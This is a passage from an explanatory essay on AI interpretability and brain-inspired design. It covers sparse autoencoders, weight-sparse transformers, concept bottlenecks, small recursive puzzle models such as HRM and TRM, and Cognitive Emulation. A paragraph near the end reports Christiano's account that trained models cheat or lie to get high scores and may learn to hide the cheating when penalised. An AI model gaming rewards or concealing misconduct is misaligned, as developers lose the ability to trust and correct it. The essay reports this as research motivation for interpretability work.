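The 10% figure probably understates the performance lost, for two reasons. First, the autoencoder replaced the activity at only one layer, so the computations before and after it were still as hard to read. Second, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many of the features aren't readable either, because they respond to no clear pattern or to things unrelated to their apparent meaning. People can also mistake a wrong explanation of a feature for a good one. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop"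 and "can't stop". An existing scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that it responds to "stop", even though the feature doesn't respond to many other uses of the word. Rebuilding GPT-4's activity from such labels would presumably have lost more performance.

### Replacing the computation as well

Methods developed since the GPT-4 work try to replace some of a model's computation as well as describe its activity. A transcoder takes the input to one of the network's blocks and learns to predict the block's output using a small number of active features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion to the study of how Claude adds 36 and 59, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate version in which each feature can contribute to all the later layers. When they replaced the original blocks with these features throughout an 18-layer model, the most likely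 next word stayed the same in about half of the cases they tested.

To study a particular prompt, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the replacement and the original. The output then matches the original's exactly, and they can trace how the readable features contributed to it. But nobody can interpret the numbers in the error term, so a system that needs it isn't a cleaned-up design, even if the rest is clear.

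Even this replacement covers only part of the network. Barez and colleagues explain that it approximates the blocks between the attention steps, and that the tracing method takes the attention patterns as given. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. The 60–80% figure isn't comparable with the loss for GPT-4 or the share of matching words for the 18-layer model, so we can't use it to measure how fast fidelity has improved.

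Two results from 2026 suggest that some of the lost performance came from the translation. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with its own neurons as with an autoencoder's features. Neurons are already part of the model, so tracing a circuit through them adds no reconstruction error, though researchers still have to work out what each neuron does. Draye and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, retrained a language model so that each attention head uses only a few earlier words, and its performance stayed close to the original's. Apparently much of the original model's attention was unnecessary, and removing it made the remaining circuits easier to trace.

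### Training with few connections

An autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but each feature may still interact with many others. Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore restricted the connections themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the others. They started with all the weights available and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

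The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average activity. That loss means giving the right answer a probability of about 86% on (geometric) average. When a sparse model and a dense one (an ordinary model with few zero weights) had the same loss on code in general, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

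Some circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. A second circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket when a nested list needed two. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

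How much performance drops depends on the size of the model. If the total number of weights stays fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. If the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, those weights have more possible positions, and both the loss and the circuit size go down. A large sparse model can therefore match the performance of a smaller dense one and still be easier to read.

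Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, dividing the computation by 100 raises the loss by 26%, and dividing it by 1,000 raises it by 41%.

Readability doesn't explain all of that. Current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros make this inefficient. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits specialised for these blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. The training method also leaves many units permanently inactive, which better methods might prevent. But the researchers don't think sparse models can ever fully catch up, because even a chip designed for them would need extra space to route every weight separately. A note from the same project, *the difference between activation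 sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the inefficiency "terrible".

They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. As one alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from very small models, but the method would let people keep the dense model's performance and use the sparse one to study it.

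### Does a small circuit describe the model?

A small circuit that does a task well may still be a bad description of how the full model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks.

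He then gave the circuit-finding algorithm a task the model had no reason to have learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that did this more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. So the algorithm finds smaller circuits for tasks the model really performs, but it can also assemble a working circuit for a nonsensical task from whatever units are available.

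Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. If the two people are always of opposite sex, a circuit can predict the pronoun from the sex of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with a man and a woman, then tested them on sentences with two men or two women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits were small and looked sensible but got these sentences almost entirely wrong, because they used a different method from the model.

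These failures concern the algorithm that extracts circuits, and Drori says they have little bearing on sparse training itself. He also froze unused units at zero, whereas the OpenAI team froze them at their average activity. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected it made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 units.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied what single weights do across ordinary text rather than on chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if, on text the language model hadn't seen, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid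 at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

In the OpenAI team's sparse model, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for his dense one and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The rates depend a good deal on which language model writes the rules, but their order across the four models does not. The rates are low partly because the rules could refer only to nearby words, so a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail, even though that rule is easy to state.

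Such a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The study also didn't measure a performance gap, because nobody replaced the weights with their descriptions. The 85% of weights without a reliable rule might matter a great deal or hardly at all, and many of them have effects so small the researchers could barely detect them. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a reliable rule.

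### Models built from named concepts

Builders can also choose the concepts before training a model. In a concept bottleneck, each unit of one layer stands for a named concept, such as "complains about the service", and the rest of the network has to work from those units. Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied this idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) and reported that their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones at classification tasks such as telling good reviews from bad or sorting news by topic.

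Sorting news takes a limited number of concepts, but nobody can list every concept someone might need to write a letter, so models that generate text usually have an additional route for information that doesn't fit the named concepts. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues built one for protein sequences in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2025), with up to 3 billion weights, and reported that it predicted sequences about as well as conventional models. Guide Labs, which Ismail co-founded, released a general language model called Steerling-8B in February 2026. It divides its activity into concepts people named, concepts it discovered during training, and a remainder. The company claimed that the model had about 90% of the capability of existing models and was trained on less data.

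All of these results come from the developers. "90% of the capability" has no standard meaning, and comparing models trained on different data can't isolate the effect of the concepts. An outside team could train the same network on the same data with and without the concept layer, then disable the unnamed route and measure again. Without that last step, a model could show no performance gap because the unnamed route handled all the difficult computation. The named units can also carry extra information. If a unit for "complaint" takes the value 0.73 in one review and 0.74 in another, later layers may use the difference for something unrelated to complaints.

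An earlier attempt to make neurons more readable shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a kind of competition:

SoLU(*u*) = *u* · softmax(*u*)

For three neurons with inputs of 4, 1 and 0, the outputs are about 3.74, 0.05 and 0. The strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the others end up near zero, which encourages each neuron to specialise. More neurons came to represent one recognisable thing, but the models performed worse. Adding a step that rescales the outputs restored the performance. However, Barez and colleagues recount that this step can amplify the faint signals, which the network can then use to store overlapping patterns again. The researchers described these patterns as "smuggled" through. Performance recovered when the network could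 again store information in this unreadable form, which suggests that the information was useful.

### Where readable models keep up

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that when data come as a table with meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones once someone has prepared the data carefully. Outside language, people often assume without checking that a readable model must perform worse, and Rudin objected to this.

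One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 100 pieces of information and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules instead. The result predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
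- anyone with more than three earlier offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much the same independently in 2018. In their test COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a simple formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time.

Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. Their readable model adds up separate scores for each fact about the patient and for a few pairs of facts, and doctors can see every score on a graph. If you pick one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, does so about 85% of the time.

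Rudin also explained why this should be common. If a data set allows many different models to perform almost equally well, a readable one is likely to be among them. That is plausible for arrests and pneumonia, where chance strongly influences the outcome and every method soon reaches a limit, so a more complicated model can improve little on a simple one.

Her argument gives much less reason to expect a readable language model. Text contains an enormous number of regularities, most of them rare, and a model can nearly always lower its loss slightly by learning one more. The tables also come with concepts that people chose before training, such as age and earlier offences. A language model gets only a sequence of words and has to form its own concepts. Loosemore expected forming concepts to require the messy mechanisms. So the results on tables refute the idea that making a model readable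 always lowers its performance, but they don't test his claim.

Rudin and her colleagues have worked with images as well as tables. They built classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the beak of a known species of bird. The researchers reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But a trained network still does the comparing, so people can see which beak the classifier matched to the new one, but not how it calculated their similarity.

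### What is in the remainder?

If a translation of a language model leaves part of the model unexplained, and the model performs worse without that part, the part might have a structure that researchers haven't recognised yet. It might instead have no description much shorter than the numbers themselves, and only this second possibility would support Loosemore's view.

The 2024 autoencoder study by Gao and colleagues has some evidence on this. They fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. With 32 features active at a time, it works out at roughly

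error = 0.20 + 1.49 · *n*^(−0.163)

where *n* is the number of features, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activity. For 16 million features this gives 0.30. For a trillion, far beyond anything they tried, it gives 0.22. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, but if the formula holds, even those would leave a fifth of the variation unexplained. Letting 128 features be active lowers the floor only from 0.20 to about 0.18.

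The researchers hadn't expected a floor. They suggested that the activity might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that no dictionary can compress. One example of such structure is the circle on which language models represent the days of the week. The circle is easy to describe, but an autoencoder that describes everything with separate features of varying strength has to cover it with many small pieces.

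Joshua Engels, who led the work on that circle, and his colleagues studied the errors directly in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activity. Pure noise wouldn't be predictable in this way, so much of the error has structure that autoencoders miss. That structure may not be meaningful to people, though, and the other half of the error was harder to account for. They also found that larger autoencoders performed poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

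The rise in loss can't settle the question either. Leaving out the remainder raises the loss, so at least some of it matters. But a reconstruction also gives later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, and some of the rise may come from that, as in any ablation.

A dictionary of a trillion clear features would be too long for anyone to read, but it would be scruffy rather than messy. The OpenAI team that trained the sparse models expects the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large even if all goes well, and thinks people may need other AI systems to make sense of them. It also says capable models may do some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In its own models, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things, especially in harder tasks. The team suspects that a little of this overlap may be a better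 way to compute, in which case training will keep restoring it.

Drori found something closer to Loosemore's missing 1%. He ranked the units in his models by how much removing each one hurt performance on a task, then compared the top 20 or so with the circuits he had extracted. Many of the most important units weren't in the circuits. They were active on nearly all text, and he couldn't see any meaning in what they responded to. He suspects that they keep the network's activity within its normal range, much as a constant would. If so, people can describe what these units do, as they eventually could for the stray cells in Thompson's tone detector, and a designer could build in the same function deliberately.

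## Does making a system more brain-like make it better?

Loosemore advised builders to stay as close as possible to the human design, because he thought evolution had found a region of possible designs where small errors do little harm. Few AI researchers have followed the human design nearly that closely, but many have borrowed a feature or two from the brain and credited those features for their results. Others can check such claims by ablation.

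### A model with two speeds

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, consists mainly of two small networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, intended one for slow, abstract planning and the other for fast, detailed computation. The fast network updates its state twice while the slow one waits, and then the slow network updates once:

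*fast* ← *F*(*fast* + *slow* + *puzzle*)

*slow* ← *S*(*slow* + *fast*)

HRM goes through this cycle twice and reads an answer from the slow state. It does this for up to 16 rounds, each starting where the last one stopped. During training, it gets feedback on its answer after every round.

HRM's design follows some broad facts about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do, and feedback between areas lets the brain refine its first impressions. Wang and colleagues also wanted a biologically plausible way to train the model. A network that runs for many steps normally has to store every step to compute its gradient, and a brain probably can't replay its history like that. HRM therefore computes the gradient from only the last step of each network.

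HRM did well for its size. It has 27 million weights and learned each kind of task from about 1,000 examples, though for some tasks the researchers added altered copies, such as rotated or recoloured ones. One test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that predates the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has two attempts to make the same change to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus on which the language models in the comparison scored zero.

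Wang and colleagues then compared HRM with the cortex of a mouse. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction *i*. Equal variation in four directions gives a ratio of 4, while 97% in one direction and 1% in each of the other three gives about 1.06. Before training on Sudoku, the slow and fast networks both had ratios near 41. After training, the slow network's ratio was 90 and the fast network's was 30. The ratio is also larger in higher areas of the mouse cortex than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 2.98 between HRM's slow and fast networks.

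The resemblance is weak, because many systems could have one part whose activity varies more than another's. The slow state also has to hold the answer, and Sudoku solutions differ in many ways, which might be enough to explain the slow state's higher ratio. Wang and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps HRM reason.

### What did the work?

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the benchmark organisers' own tests of HRM in 2025. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The organisers called the first result impressive for such a small model but didn't consider the second meaningful progress.

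They then replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings and it used less computation. With only one round, the two models did equally well.

The rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when it had only one round to answer.

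HRM's hierarchy contributed little, but this doesn't quite show that ideas from the brain were useless, because Wang and colleagues also justified the repeated rounds of refinement by pointing to feedback in the brain. However, ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined repeated refinement with a learned rule for when to stop, so a builder could have found the useful part of HRM without knowing any neuroscience.

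HRM's skills are also less general than its name suggests. Its input is the grid it has to change and a learned code for that version of the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples. It can therefore be used only on puzzles whose examples were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it on only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set.

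### Taking the brain out

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought that the biological arguments made it hard to tell why HRM was built as it was. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the repeated rounds but replaced the two networks with a single network of two layers. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a much plainer account of the two states. One, *y*, is the current answer, and the other, *z*, is scratch work. The network updates the scratch work six times and then the answer once:

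*z* ← *f*(*x* + *y* + *z*)

*y* ← *f*(*y* + *z*)

where *x* is the puzzle. TRM has 7 million weights and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. On the hard Sudokus, a version with 5 million weights scored 87.4%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau put some of HRM's features back one at a time to see what they did to the Sudoku score.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
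|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Gradient through the last steps only | 56.5% |

HRM's biologically plausible method for training on long chains of activity hurt performance the most by far, lowering the score by 31 points compared with the ordinary method. It does save memory, which can matter on larger problems.

The reported sizes of these models leave out the table of puzzle codes, which holds about 449 million more learned numbers, according to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026). With the table included, TRM is only about 4% smaller than HRM.

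Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried removing one of the two states, and the Sudoku score fell to 71.9%. Using seven states gave 77.6%. She took these results as support for her view that the model needs one state for its answer and another for its intermediate steps. But the two states also change at different speeds, as HRM's do, so the results don't show whether the difference in speed helps.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found that they were. Their model has one state *s*, and each number in it follows the rule

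*s* ← (1 − *a*) · *s* + *a* · *new value*

The rate *a* ranges from 1, which replaces the old number completely, to 1/49. After 30 steps, the slowest numbers keep about 54% of their earlier value. The model's answer comes only from the slower half. It solved 91.2% of the Sudokus at the end of training, compared with 81.9% with one shared rate and 55.0% with no averaging. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

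This supports the HRM designers' idea that working at several speeds helps. But the benefit didn't require two networks or a hierarchy, and engineers had been building networks with several speeds for years. Glass and colleagues can also explain how the slow numbers keep the network from fitting its training puzzles too closely, so a designer can understand everything they borrowed.

The evidence on separate networks is more mixed than the Sudoku table suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate networks with the same total number of weights. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks were slightly better on Sudoku. Most of the gains in the paper's own model came from steadier training, especially from limiting how far the state could move at each step.

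### How the small models compare with large ones

| System | Weights, without puzzle codes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Cognizant | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 97.5% | 90.4% |

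The Claude Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's July 2026 article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which cites ARC Prize. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on a vast range of material, and it can also write letters and software. The small models learned only from puzzles and can do nothing else, so they don't compete with Opus 5 as general systems, but they show how much a model can learn from very little data.

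The small models' scores are also for public puzzles, and these models tend to do worse on hidden ones. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) trained a TRM that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. He got 6.67% on hidden puzzles within a competition's computing limits.

The small model with the highest score is the least brain-inspired. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer whose designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and gave it access to one of the puzzle's examples. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. This is the company's own claim, and the model is larger than HRM. But an independent programmer, Vakde, had already matched TRM with a plain transformer that he trained in an hour and a half, as described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

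The best Sudoku system is tdoku, a hand-written solver older than any of these. Wang and colleagues measured how hard their puzzles were by counting the guesses tdoku had to take back, an average of 22 per puzzle. So a cleaned-up design can solve the puzzles that HRM got wrong.

None of this closely tests Loosemore's advice. HRM took a general principle from neuroscience and built it from transformer layers, which he could fairly say is nowhere near a copy. The results do show that a brain-like feature can impress people without contributing much to performance, and that you have to remove the feature to measure its contribution.

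### Do better models resemble brains more?

Researchers can also ask whether networks become more brain-like as they improve. If the brain's way of working is the best one, this might happen even if nobody intends it.

For a while this seemed to happen in vision. To measure the resemblance, researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. For each neuron they recorded, they fit a formula that predicts its response from a weighted sum of the network's units. They then test the formula on new images. Because a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image, no model can predict it perfectly, and researchers usually divide by the best correlation that the noise allows:

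score = *r* / *r*ₘₐₓ

If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6 and the limit is 0.8, the score is 0.75.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT compared many networks and found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system. They hadn't trained the networks on neural recordings. In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues combined several such tests into a ranking called Brain-Score. Networks' similarity to the brain rose with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising photographs, up to about 70%, but above that the relation was weak.

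In *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* (2025), Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre found that on three benchmarks, networks' resemblance to primate vision levelled off as they approached or passed human accuracy, and in some cases declined. They suspect that the best networks now use visual strategies that primates don't. If so, the brain's strategy is only one of several that work, and engineers have found others by optimizing for accuracy alone.

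But a high score may not show that a network is organised like a brain. The formula can use any weighted mixture of thousands of units, so it may predict well even from a network that is organised quite differently. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared many networks and found that very different designs predicted human visual cortex about equally well. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that networks with high scores fail to reproduce many findings from psychology. For example, some rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape.

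High and falling scores are therefore both poor evidence about whether a network contains the brain's mechanisms. The scores are also a problem for Loosemore's purposes because, if a mind depends on a few odd mechanisms, a model could leave them all out and still predict most neurons' responses to a photograph.

Making a network more brain-like on purpose is more informative. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this by putting a fixed model of the first stage of visual cortex in front of ordinary image classifiers. The classifiers became better at handling corrupted images and images altered to fool them, but lost a few points of accuracy on clean ones. Part of the benefit came from random noise that imitated the unreliable firing of real neurons. In hindsight this is easy to explain, since a small alteration is less likely to fool a network whose signals already vary.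 But a designer cleaning up the visual system would probably have removed the noise first, and would have thought this was an improvement if they had tested only clean images.

### Language models and the brain

Research on language has found a similar pattern. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The models that predicted the next word best also predicted brain activity best, while performance on other language tasks made little difference. In 2023, Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found that predictions of brain scans kept improving as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

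Other measures stopped improving much earlier. People slow down at unexpected words, so a model's loss on each word can predict how long people will spend reading that word. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones, probably because they have memorised so much that they predict rare words better than people do. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models during training. The models' resemblance to the brain's language areas grew while they were learning grammar and then mostly levelled off, although they kept improving at reasoning and knowledge of the world.

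That pattern makes sense because the language areas are a small part of the brain, and much of what people do with language depends on other areas. A model can therefore get better at reasoning without becoming more like the language areas.

Researchers also have to be careful about how they split the recordings into a set for fitting and a set for testing. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is hearing. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that if neighbouring scans end up in different sets, a formula that uses only the time of each scan can predict the recordings better than a language model can. Some of the impressive early scores came from data split this way.

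### Copying the cortex

The Thousand Brains Project follows the cortex more closely than HRM does. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the company Numenta, started it to test his theory of how the cortex works. The cortex contains many thousands of narrow columns with broadly similar wiring. Hawkins thinks each column learns complete models of objects by tracking what it senses and where, and that the columns then vote on what they are sensing.

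The project's first system, Monty, has modules that act as columns. Each module moves a small sensor over an object and stores a model of which features are where. To recognise the object later, it compares new features and movements with its stored models. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), by Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues, reports tests on 77 simulated household objects, in which Monty had to identify each object and its orientation. It performed well despite noise and unfamiliar orientations, and voting among modules made it faster.

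Monty's claimed advantage is in learning. It can add a new object after seeing a few views of it, without losing the old ones, and the team reported that it needed far less computation than a vision transformer, a standard kind of image network. This is of some interest because ordinary networks tend to forget old tasks when they train on new ones, though forgetting is much easier to avoid when a system stores each object as a separate model. The test also had few objects, and recognising objects by their shape is very different from understanding language.

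Monty fits awkwardly into Loosemore's argument. Its builders started from the brain, as he advised, but they copied a theory of the cortex that gives each part a stated job. Someone can inspect a module's model of a mug. If Monty eventually performs as well as its builders hope, it will be an example of a cleaned-up design that works.

### Where brains are still ahead

People who favour brain-like designs can point out that benchmarks measure accuracy and mostly ignore the data and energy a system uses. A child hears fewer than 100 million words before the age of about 13, while leading language models train on trillions. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 3 megawatt-hours over 18 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3 in 2020, some 400 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, since millions of people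 could then use the same trained model, but the difference is large.

A more brain-like system wouldn't necessarily learn from less data. The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Many entrants imitated childhood by starting with simple text before moving on to harder text. This mostly didn't help, and the best entry was a modified transformer. The order of the text may be the wrong thing to copy, since children also learn through sight, touch and conversation.

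An idea from neuroscience did better with forgetting. Synapses in the brain can become harder to change after they have been useful, and in 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind imitated this by adding a penalty to the loss on a new task:

Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of a weight after training on the old task, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. Their network could learn several Atari games in turn and keep much of its skill at each, though it didn't play as well as separate networks trained on one game each. The penalty's purpose is easy to state, as is that of the slow numbers in Glass's model.

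The brain has been a decent source of ideas, at least when people tested which part of the idea mattered. Loosemore wanted a much closer copy of the brain, but hardly anyone has tried to build one that has to perform well. The closest attempts are simulations of real nervous systems, which researchers judge mainly by how well they match the animal. Nobody knows whether more detail would help, and the failure of a loose imitation like HRM's hierarchy is weak evidence either way.

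### How much of the brain would anyone need to copy?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks most of the brain's disorder is in a part where builders could do without it. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two subsystems. One acquires almost all its knowledge during a person's life. It includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains many specific innate drives and reactions, such as hunger, disgust and the fear of heights. It steers the learning subsystem by supplying rewards and other signals.

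Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to be fairly simple compared with the knowledge it produces. One reason is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, and parts of it can take over unfamiliar jobs. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and its neurons came to respond to visual patterns. Some neuroscientists put more weight on the differences between areas of the cortex. Even if the algorithm is simple, it may have settings that are very hard to find.

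Byrnes's remaining 4% is a little like Loosemore's 1%, but the two would matter in different ways. The innate drives, such as hunger and fear, are a scruffy collection of parts that each evolved to do a job. They also mostly determine what a person wants and pays attention to. If Byrnes is right, a builder who left them out could still have a powerful learner, though possibly one with very inhuman goals. He therefore thinks people should study the drives before anyone builds such a system.

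Language models give his view some support, because they learned a great deal from a simple loss without hunger or fear. However, they learned it from text written by people who felt both. Curiosity and an interest in faces help determine what a child learns from, and a system without human writing to imitate might need something similar to get started.

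## Is a readable but weaker system worth building?

Some researchers would give up a good deal of performance for an AI system whose behaviour they could predict. They want to know in advance what it can and can't do and how it will approach a task. They can learn little of this from a high benchmark score, which a model can get in ways they would object to.

*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises a series of 2026 lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. According to the summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes is reliable yet. A model that has stopped cheating may look the same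 from the outside as one that now hides it, but a developer who could read the model's mechanisms might be able to tell them apart.

### Reasoning in human steps

Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture in London in 2022. In February 2023 the company proposed Cognitive Emulation, a plan to build AI systems that people could read from the start. The systems would solve problems with human-like reasoning, in steps a person can follow, and would stay within the range of human ability.

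"Emulation" here refers to reasoning, not neurons. A step could run on ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it did what the corresponding human step does and had no hidden side effects. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works in ways nobody understands. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was used. Similarly, the programming language Rust requires programmers to label code that bypasses its memory checks "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

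Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) rules out scaling models without limit, autonomous agents and swarms, large black boxes, and training a system's entire behaviour end to end. Builders would instead divide a job into small procedures and use language models sparingly, for specific tasks. For an insurance claim, one procedure might extract the accident date, another check it against the policy, and a third draft a letter. If the letter is wrong, someone can find the faulty step and correct it. Such corrections matter because errors accumulate. A chain of 20 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 82% of the time, but if people catch and fix half of the errors, the success rate rises to about 90%.

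Conjecture said these systems would deliberately be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were aiming for. In return, it promised guarantees about what a system would do and why, and a chance for people to intervene. The main remaining danger would be that people misuse the system.

Cognitive Emulation doesn't fit the usual division between brain-like and cleaned-up designs, because it would reason like a human but is also meant to be readable. Conjecture wanted human reasoning without the odd parts that Loosemore hoped to preserve, and expected builders could leave out most emotions and desires too. If Loosemore is right about the missing 1%, Cognitive Emulation would probably leave it out along with everything else that looks unnecessary.

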